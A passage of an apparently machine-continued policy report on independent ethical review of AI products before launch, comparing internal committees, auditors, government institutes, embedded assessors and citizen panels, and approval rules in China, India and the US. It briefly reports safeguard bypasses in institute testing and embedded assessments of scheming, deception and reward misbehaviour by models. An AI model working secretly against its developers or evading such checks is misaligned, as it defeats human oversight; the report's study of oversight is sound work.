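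Experienced reviewers seem to judge more consistently. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a study of over 50,000 European Union grant applications in which reviewers disagreed less if they had worked on earlier rounds of the same scheme. But a board may become consistent only by its own peculiar standards. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* summarises research on Swedish animal ethics committees, which found that a committee's traditions influenced its decisions. If one board handles every case, an unfair tradition affects every developer, and there is no other panel whose decisions could reveal it.

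Since November 2016, France has randomly assigned each medical study to one of about 40 standing ethics committees. Before that, sponsors chose the committee, and nine committees had handled half the studies covered by an industry survey. The French Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à la désignation aléatoire des comités de protection* (2018) credits random assignment with reducing closeness between sponsors and committee members and spreading the work more evenly.

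But some committees received studies in fields where they couldn't find an expert. Reviews took an average of 70 to 85 days, against a legal maximum of 60, partly because sponsors were slow to reply. In October 2018, France restricted the random draw to committees that were available and competent to judge the study, according to AP-HP's *Loi n°2018-892 du 17 octobre 2018 relative à la désignation aléatoire* (2018). The Sénat had wanted each committee to decide whether it lacked the competence, rather than have the health ministry sort committees by specialty. According to French Business Law, extensions of an earlier study go back to the committee that reviewed the original so that its knowledge isn't lost.

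A country with enough AI products to review could copy the French approach by appointing several boards with staggered three-year terms and drawing one for each product. A smaller country could draw a new panel for each product, with permanent staff to keep a searchable record of past decisions. In both systems, the people who reviewed the original product should also review any major update.

### Making decisions more consistent

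Written criteria help most when panels disagree about a rule. The three British committees that rejected the trial in premature babies objected to the same form of consent, and Gale and colleagues concluded that committees needed guidance on it. An AI authority could replace "adequate protection for children" with a minimum rate at which the homework chatbot must refer distressed children to an adult. But criteria leave plenty of room for judgement. In *Structured peer review*, a trial at 23 journals, reviewers answered the same specific questions, yet on the questions reported they agreed at least partially only 52–72% of the time. Hesselberg and colleagues expect only gradual gains from clearer criteria.

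To calibrate their judgments, all reviewers can assess the same few old cases each year and compare their answers, much as the English committees do. Some of these cases should contain a planted defect, because otherwise reviewers may become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

Panels should also give reasons that address each criterion. Trace and Kolstoe often couldn't tell from the minutes of the herbal medicine exercise why one committee refused and another gave provisional approval. A developer that is refused without clear reasons doesn't know what to fix, and the next panel has no precedent to follow.

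An appeal can correct a wrong refusal that resulted from which reviewers happened to be drawn. In France, a sponsor whose study is refused can ask for a second opinion from another randomly drawn committee. In the five-reviewer example, a four-vote rule with one appeal to a new panel would approve 93% of sound applications and 6% of unsound ones. A three-vote rule without an appeal would approve about as many sound applications but 16% of unsound ones. Most of this advantage disappears if both panels have the blind spot described above, so the appeal panel should include different expertise. The law should allow only one appeal, or developers will keep appealing until a panel approves.

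Appeals reveal only mistaken refusals, because a developer won't contest a mistaken approval. The authority can look for both kinds of mistake by sending a random sample of cases to a second panel without telling either panel. NeurIPS did this for 10% of its papers, which added about 10% to the reviewers' workload. At that rate, an authority with 200 cases a year would get only 20 pairs of decisions. If five pairs disagreed, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, so an authority should duplicate a larger share in its first years. When two panels disagree, a third should read both sets of reasons before the product launches.

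## How do other ways of reviewing AI systems compare?

Outside China, few AI systems go before an official expert panel. The developer's own staff usually carry out any review before launch, sometimes with help from a government laboratory or a firm the developer hires. Since autumn 2026, a few outside assessors have also worked in developers' offices. Some legislators want the state to license private auditors, and a few governments have asked ordinary people what they think.

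### Committees inside the developer

Under Microsoft's internal review process, staff must report a project to a central "sensitive uses" team if it could affect someone's legal position or life chances, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. According to the company's 2024 transparency report, the team had received over 900 cases since 2019, including 300 in 2023. Nearly 70% of the 2023 cases involved generative AI.

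One review concerned a tool that can imitate a person's voice from recordings. Microsoft decided to offer it only to approved customers for approved uses, and added checks that the speaker had taken part. Internal reviewers are well placed to suggest such changes because they can see everything and speak up while the design is still easy to change. But they are employees, so executives who want the launch can overrule them, and the company decides what the public hears. Readers can't tell from the number of cases how many products the team stopped.

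Appointing outsiders to a company's ethics board doesn't solve this. In 2022 the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, voted 8–4 against a small police trial of drones armed with them. Weeks later Axon announced it was developing such drones to stop school shootings. It paused the project as nine board members resigned.

Internal reports can also contain mistakes that colleagues miss. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had cited a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

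### Auditors the developer hires

An outside firm is more likely to notice such mistakes, but if the developer picks and pays the firm, it has the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's pollution auditors had.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can sign the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign must commission qualified independent evaluators as well as run their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one they have already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and find nobody qualified. A public call that stays open for 20 working days counts as a proper search. Developers send the results to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where that helps to manage the risks.

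Every signatory to the code must examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation is close to what an ethics panel would ask about the homework chatbot.

Hired auditors can examine fairness if the law requires it. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in a 2024 study and found published audits for only 18. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers, but employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so outsiders can't tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring it.

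Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the client. They define four levels of assurance and recommend that all leading AI developers start with the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice. They say developers with the most advanced models should soon reach level 2, which gives auditors deeper access to internal records.

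Two of their other proposals would suit an ethical review. Their audits would cover social harms such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, which most safety tests leave out. An audit's findings would also lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a change of model.

### Auditors licensed by the state

Under a licensing scheme, the government decides who may audit, and it can withdraw a licence from a careless or corrupt auditor. In the United States, the draft Great American AI Act would use independent verification organisations in this way. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems. In its original form, the bill also gave developers of certified systems some protection against injury lawsuits, which might attract developers to such a scheme.

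That protection is a strong incentive to get certified, but it also encourages looking for the easiest certifier. Licensing certifiers only guarantees that they meet a minimum standard, so the government might still need to assign them at random.

Auditors also need oversight, and Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. US companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors, but the board registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or ban them.

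The board found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023. Inspectors pick many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. The companies' accounts also weren't necessarily wrong. Still, the audit firms had detailed standards and two decades of experience with inspections, which newly licensed AI auditors would lack.

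### Government testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, employ their own testers with public money, so their funding doesn't depend on pleasing developers. However, they need developers' cooperation to test a model before launch.

In November 2024 the two institutes, then under different names, published the results of joint tests of an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards worked. The US testers tried publicly known tricks for getting round the safeguards, most of which worked. The institutes tested the model before Anthropic launched it, but published the results four weeks after the launch.

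OpenAI has also given the institutes early access. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and with private laboratories. Assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final launch candidates.

However, developers can refuse to submit a model for testing before release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute in September 2026. The institute can test a model after release like any other customer, but by then users have it too. A law could require early access without giving the institute a veto. This would at least stop developers from choosing which models the institute can test before release.

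Most of this work and most private testing concern catastrophic misuse and security. The outside tests that OpenAI lists for GPT-5 covered long tasks done independently, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. A model could pass all of these tests and still give worse explanations to children who write in a second language.

Government testers could study social effects as well. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, some of them from the UK institute, measured how much 19 models changed the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An ethics panel could use such results when judging a chatbot that discusses elections, but repeating a research project like this for every product would be very expensive.

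### Assessors embedded in the developer

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading AI developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He cited as a precedent the supervisors that some regulators place inside large banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions.

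On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

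METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR on the most important points.

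An earlier project seems to have lost less to redaction. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Closer access may expose reviewers to more secrets, but two projects on different questions can't establish that.

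Embedded reviewers have also publicly disagreed with the company hosting them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company committee might have reached the same view, but the public would probably not have heard about it.

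OpenAI's agreements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors.

| Assessor | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | Examine the inside of models to monitor and debug training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |
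| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Check how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks, starting in early December |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for embedded assessment most fully. Transluce is a nonprofit, and OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. They can use a handful of models and read the models' raw reasoning, but Transluce stresses that this is not "employee-like" access. They can request more access and will publicly report any requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

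OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that exist only inside the company. This rule is awkward for anyone who wants review before launch, because a model awaiting launch is still internal. If Transluce found that such a model manipulated users, it could tell the board but apparently not the public.

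Under an unusual rule, Apollo Research can publish what it learns in interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. The rule would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned over lunch that a monitoring system had been off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI also can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

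Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also requires time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but it mainly helps the company if the finding is that it misled its users.

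The harshest critic of these arrangements is SE Gyges (2026), who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and SE Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would have to withdraw. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The last point is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access after an unwelcome report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The November reports show that METR is willing to publish criticism, but not what would happen if it recommended against a profitable launch.

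In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries instead that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science supports it, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might escape human control. If the methods depend on the assessor's judgement, readers need to see the evidence, so redactions do more harm. The same is true of ethical assessments, which also depend on judgement.

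Embedded assessors suit questions that take months of access to answer, such as whether a company drops safety tests when it falls behind schedule. They won't scale easily to thousands of applications, particularly if charities have to pay for them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that even at the leading developers they may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions. None of OpenAI's four assignments covers whether its products treat different groups fairly.

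### Citizen panels

A citizen panel consists of ordinary people who hear evidence, discuss it and give advice. Organisers usually invite a large number of people at random, then draw a group from the volunteers that matches the population in traits such as age, sex and education. In 2024, Belgium convened 60 people in this way to discuss AI over three weekends. The draw doesn't remove every bias, because people who volunteer are probably more interested in AI than the general population.

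The clearest results come from two British citizens' juries held in 2019, which Sabine van der Veer and colleagues described in 2021. Each jury had 18 members, recruited to be representative of the public, and met for five days. The jurors compared three imaginary AI systems. The more accurate a system was, the less it could explain its decisions. The jurors chose between them for four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys with patients, selecting job applicants, and deciding which offenders should go on a rehabilitation programme.

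The jurors preferred accuracy for the two medical uses, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for hiring and criminal justice. They reasoned that an explanation can help a rejected applicant do better next time and can help people notice a biased system.

A statistician can measure how much accuracy a system loses when it has to explain its decisions, but is no better qualified than a job applicant to decide whether the explanation is worth that loss. Experts are also no better qualified than other people to answer many of the questions in an ethical impact assessment. Parents and teachers can judge whether a homework chatbot should tell a lonely twelve-year-old "I'm always here for you". They can also say whether they understand its privacy notice, which the lawyer who wrote it can't reliably judge.

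But juries can't easily tell whether the developer's figures are right, and they depend on whoever frames the question. The British jurors had to choose between accuracy and explanation, although some real systems offer both. Juries are also small. If 11 of 18 jurors favour a system, support in the whole population could be from about 39% to 80%, even if the jury is a random sample.

Holding a five-day citizens' jury before every launch would be impractical. It would be better for citizens to set standards for a whole class of products, such as how a children's chatbot should talk about friendship. Expert panels could then apply those standards to each case. Organisers normally publish the citizens' recommendations in full, but governments and companies are free to ignore them.

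### When public reviewers work better

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compared nine auditing regimes in other industries, including aircraft safety, company accounts, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt outsiders, risks were uncertain, and checking a company's claims was costly or involved sensitive information. They also did more of it in industries with a few large companies. Private auditors can adapt more quickly to a big market with many firms, but they are less independent if the company under review selects them.

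The researchers therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a leading model's internals. Private firms, supervised by public bodies, could audit a company's management and security, and test models by sending them queries. A large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees for this.

The study covers only nine cases and shows who does the auditing in each industry without measuring how well it works. Its reasoning is still useful for generative AI, because models and applications call for different reviewers. A public institute suits the leading models, since only a few companies make them and their secrets are valuable. Supervised private auditors suit applications, since thousands of companies make them and testers can learn a lot about a product such as a homework chatbot by talking to it.

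Different people can also handle different parts of a review. Stein and colleagues distinguish between developing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. In nuclear cybersecurity, plant staff help to collect the evidence, but only public bodies judge it. For the homework chatbot, the developer could run thousands of tests, a licensed auditor could repeat a random sample of them, and an expert panel could decide whether the results were good enough for children. The panel would then have reliable figures without needing a laboratory, and the auditor wouldn't have to make ethical decisions it has no mandate to make.

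The table compares the six mechanisms with a randomly drawn expert panel as its supporters propose it.

| Mechanism | Who picks the reviewers | Who pays | What they may see | Can they stop a launch? | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal committee | Developer | Developer | Potentially everything | Only if executives agree | Whatever the developer chooses |
| Hired auditor | Developer | Developer | Whatever the contract allows | Usually not | Often a summary, sometimes nothing |
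| State-licensed auditor | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | Whatever the licensing rules require | Only if the law makes certification compulsory | Depends on the licensing rules |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Whatever the developer agrees to share before launch | Not in the UK or US | Selected results, sometimes after launch |
| Embedded assessor | Developer chooses the organisation, and may vet its staff | Often the assessor's donors, with computing from the developer | Internal models, records and staff, within agreed limits | No | Its own report, after redactions |
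| Citizen panel | Organisers, by lot and quota | Usually a government or other sponsor | Evidence that the organisers select | No | Usually its full recommendations |
| Randomly drawn expert panel | Lot, from a pool that an authority compiles | Ideally a central fund | Whatever the law requires the developer to hand over | Yes, if the law requires its approval | Ideally its reasons and a summary |

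## What happens when a launch needs prior approval?

An expert panel can stop a bad product only if the developer has to wait for its decision before launching. Laws differ in how long developers must wait and in what happens if the authority does not respond.

| Rule, from weakest to strongest | Before launch | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an assessment | The developer publishes its study | Critics have to show afterwards that the study was wrong or the product did harm |
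| Notify an authority | The developer sends in its study | The authority has to find a fault, and a separate legal ground for acting on it |
| Wait a fixed time | The developer gives notice and waits, say, 30 days | The authority has to find grounds to object before the time runs out |
| Launch unless stopped | Nothing, unless the authority issues an order | The authority has to show that the product meets the legal test for blocking it |
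| Launch only if approved | The authority says yes | The developer has to show that the product is acceptable |

Under the first four rules, a product can launch if the authority doesn't respond, but under the fifth it cannot. If the authority falls behind, all products can therefore launch under the first four rules, while all launches are delayed under the fifth. Similarly, a product with doubtful test results can launch under the fourth rule but not under the fifth.

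Lawmakers can combine these rules. Under US merger law, for example, large companies must notify the government of a deal and usually wait 30 days, but the government has to go to court to stop it. US state laws on advanced AI are milder. California, New York and Illinois center theirs on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report.

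### China's filing procedure

China has applied the strictest rule to hundreds of chatbots and other public services, although it calls the procedure "filing". The legal basis is Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. It requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms.

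On paper this looks like notification. The 2022 rules let a provider file up to ten working days after its service starts, and give officials 30 working days to register a complete application. In practice, regulators run a separate and stricter filing for generative AI, which comes before launch:

1. The developer tests its model against the national standard for training data and answers.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with its user agreement, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions.
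3. The provincial office checks the documents, can try out the service itself, and can ask for changes.
4. The national office reviews the case and issues a filing number, which the service has to display.

A company that builds on an already filed model can usually complete a simpler local registration. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the full procedure, and Chinese lawyers generally tell clients to allow several months.

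The regulator counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them from that year, and over 600 by November 2025. It doesn't publish how many applications were refused or abandoned, so outsiders can't calculate how often the procedure stops a product.

Lawyers call China's filing requirement a licence in practice because officials judge the service itself, and a provider can't lawfully open it to the public without a filing number. It may be called a filing because the Administrative Licensing Law doesn't allow ministries to create licences through their own rules, and the Interim Measures are ministerial rules. An authority that refuses a licence must give written reasons and explain how to appeal, but a developer whose filing stalls may have no decision to appeal against.

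### India's two-week experiment

In February 2024, Google's Gemini told a user that some experts had described policies of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as fascist. A minister accused Google of breaking Indian law. On 1 March, India's IT ministry told platforms in an advisory to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users.

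The advisory didn't define either term, and every language model is unreliable to some extent. It also set no application procedure or deadline for an answer. The minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said on social media that start-ups didn't need permission, but the advisory contained no such exemption.

After industry protests, the ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version dropped the permission requirement but still told platforms to label unreliable output. Two weeks were too short to show how prior approval affects products. The episode shows that the ministry had done little work on the basic questions of who needs permission, from whom, and on what grounds.

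### The United States in 2026

The US government began holding back AI models in 2026 without a new law. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, had suggested licensing them much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, tech companies and other parts of the White House objected.

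President Trump instead signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on their hacking abilities. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). The order also states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

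Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026). By 30 June the government had lifted the restrictions, after working with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Lutnick confirmed that exporting the models no longer required a licence (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

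OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began by releasing the model to a small group of partners on 26 June. The administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The Center, a progressive think tank, considers the framework voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls it involuntary preapproval. Whether they are right depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. After the action against Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble.

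Lawyers writing for Just Security argue that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme that had no basis in a statute. But the government could hold back a model under existing export-control law without creating such a scheme. This is in some ways worse for developers than an open licensing law. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration reportedly finished its framework in August but kept it secret, and in October outsiders still didn't know which models it covered.

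### Bills before Congress

Several proposals would put the government's power on a legal footing. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Power over a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | Still in dispute in September | The government could block certain unsafe models, and the developer could go to court |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
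| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |

The Senate draft comes from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. It would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would override state AI laws. No text was public in mid-September, when Stan (2026) summarised the talks in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

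More detail is available on the other three proposals. The original text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives) proposed federal oversight of both developing and deploying leading models, but its sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since revised it. SAFE AI's three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published their plan on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

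In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three bills, partly because it could limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities. MONITOR is stricter about the launch itself because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. SAFE AI's emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months.

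A separate bipartisan bill would also apply after launch, allowing the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This fixed wait would apply to research inside the company rather than to a public launch. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, though Anthropic has delayed one of its own training runs, according to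 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

An earlier Anthropic draft, which leaked in October, would have given the government much less power to block models. The government could have blocked a model only if it threatened over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The draft would not have let the government block a companion chatbot that led a dozen teenagers to injure themselves.

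The American proposals mainly concern catastrophes that the most advanced models might cause. An ethics panel could borrow their procedures but would need its own criteria.

Meanwhile, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, have voluntarily agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

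### Sixty days in a fast market

China's two ethics reviews of a listed project can take 60 days, not counting any extension. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, or about one every 12 days. If each model needed a 60-day review, Google would have about five under review at any time (60 ÷ 12.25 ≈ 4.9), and the newest model available to users would be about five models behind the newest one Google had finished.

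If reviewers worked on all its models at once, Google could launch as often as before, but each launch would come later. A queue would be more disruptive because it would also limit the number of launches. A panel that finishes one case every 30 days can decide about 12 a year, while Google would submit about 30 a year at its autumn pace. Five developers working at that pace would need about a dozen panels.

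This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. Seven busy weeks may not be typical, and a small variant of an approved model doesn't need a full review. China's ethics review also takes place before development, so a company can plan around it. But the comparison still shows why the number of reviewers matters as much as the wording of the law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that in the United States, a rule that makes releases wait for tests is effective only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with the testing.

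### When the delay is worth it

Requiring approval is worthwhile when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of delaying products and wrongly refusing good ones. Per application, that means:

*q* × *s* × *H* > *D* + (1 − *q*) × *r* × *B*

Here *q* is the share of applications that are harmful, *s* is the chance that reviewers stop a harmful one, and *H* is the harm avoided when they do. *D* is the average cost of review and delay, *r* is the chance that reviewers refuse a good product, and *B* is what society loses when they do.

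The figures below are invented, and money is in millions of euros. In every row, reviewers refuse 6% of good products, the same rate as the earlier five-person panel that needs three votes. That panel also stops 84% of harmful products.

| Case | *q* | *s* | *H* | *D* | *B* | Expected harm avoided | Expected cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe assistant | 5% | 84% | 2 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | No |
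| Companion chatbot for teenagers | 20% | 84% | 50 | 1 | 20 | 8.4 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Same chatbot, but the panel sees only paperwork | 20% | 10% | 50 | 1 | 20 | 1.0 | 2.0 | No |
| Same chatbot, but a regulator would withdraw a harmful version soon after launch | 20% | 84% | 10 | 1 | 20 | 1.7 | 2.0 | No |
| Update that fixes a dangerous fault in the version already on sale | 20% | 84% | 50 | 8 | 20 | 8.4 | 9.0 | No |

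The answer changes three times for the same chatbot. In the third row, the panel lacks the access it needs to find the defect, so the delay brings little benefit. In the fourth, a milder rule would prevent most of the harm, so only the rest counts as a benefit of prior approval. Approval is therefore most useful for harms that happen quickly or can't be undone. The last row is a reason to give urgent safety fixes a fast track.

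The formula also applies to stricter voting rules. For the companion chatbot in the second row, requiring a fourth vote would be worth the cost only if stopping a harmful version avoided more than about €120 million of harm.

Nobody has reliable figures for applying this formula to chatbots, and people will reasonably disagree about how to value a teenager's injury. But a legislator who proposes a veto over launches should at least be able to say which row a product resembles.

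### Objections to a veto

Prior approval can protect large firms from competition. An established company keeps earning money from its old version while reviewers examine the new one. A start-up with nothing else to sell would lose €600,000 during a 60-day review if it spent €300,000 a month.

Legislators often use a size threshold to exempt smaller developers. The original FRONTIER Act covered only developers with large research budgets, which would spare smaller innovators, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The draft Great American AI Act defines frontier developers as those with revenue over $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A size threshold makes sense for dangers that only very expensive models pose, but five people with a rented model can build a harmful companion chatbot. Instead of exempting small firms, an ethics law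 would do better to offer them low fees and a binding deadline for the decision.

Governments can also misuse a veto. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. The administration could also delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president has invested. India's advisory raises a milder form of this concern because it followed an unflattering answer about the prime minister.

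The Center still thinks a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. It wants any decision to do so to be public and open to challenge in court, and suggests that Congress might be able to overrule it. A panel drawn by lot would also help, unless it only advises or the law lets it judge a model's political opinions.

In the United States, requiring a licence to launch a chatbot might violate the First Amendment. Courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires government permission to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to review films before release only if the censor had the burden of proof, acted quickly and obtained a prompt court decision. A rule that lets developers launch unless a regulator stops them would fit those conditions much better than one that requires approval first.

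Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. The law on software is also unclear. In 1999, a federal appeals panel found that requiring export licenses for encryption code unlawfully restricted speech, but the court withdrew the opinion and never issued a final ruling. A rule requiring a children's chatbot to refer suicidal users to an adult would probably be easier to defend than a rule about how it describes the government.

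Prior approval is most valuable for open-weight models, but it is also easiest to avoid for them. Once a developer publishes such a model, anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. A country can't recall those copies, and it can't easily force a foreign developer to apply for approval. A law can still cover the local companies that turn these models into products and the app stores that distribute those products. That would cover most children who use a homework chatbot, but not a determined adult who wants a model without safeguards.

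Approval can also make people too trusting. If 20% of applications are unsound and the three-vote panel reviews them all, about 4% of the products it approves will still be unsound. That is a big improvement, but a parent who sees an official approval number may assume there is no risk and stop checking the conversations. Developers may use the approval as a defence in court. Chandrasekhar promoted India's permission rule as an insurance policy for platforms that consumers might otherwise sue. The approval notice should therefore list what reviewers tested and what they didn't, and the law should state that approval doesn't excuse the developer from liability.

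### The comparison with medicines

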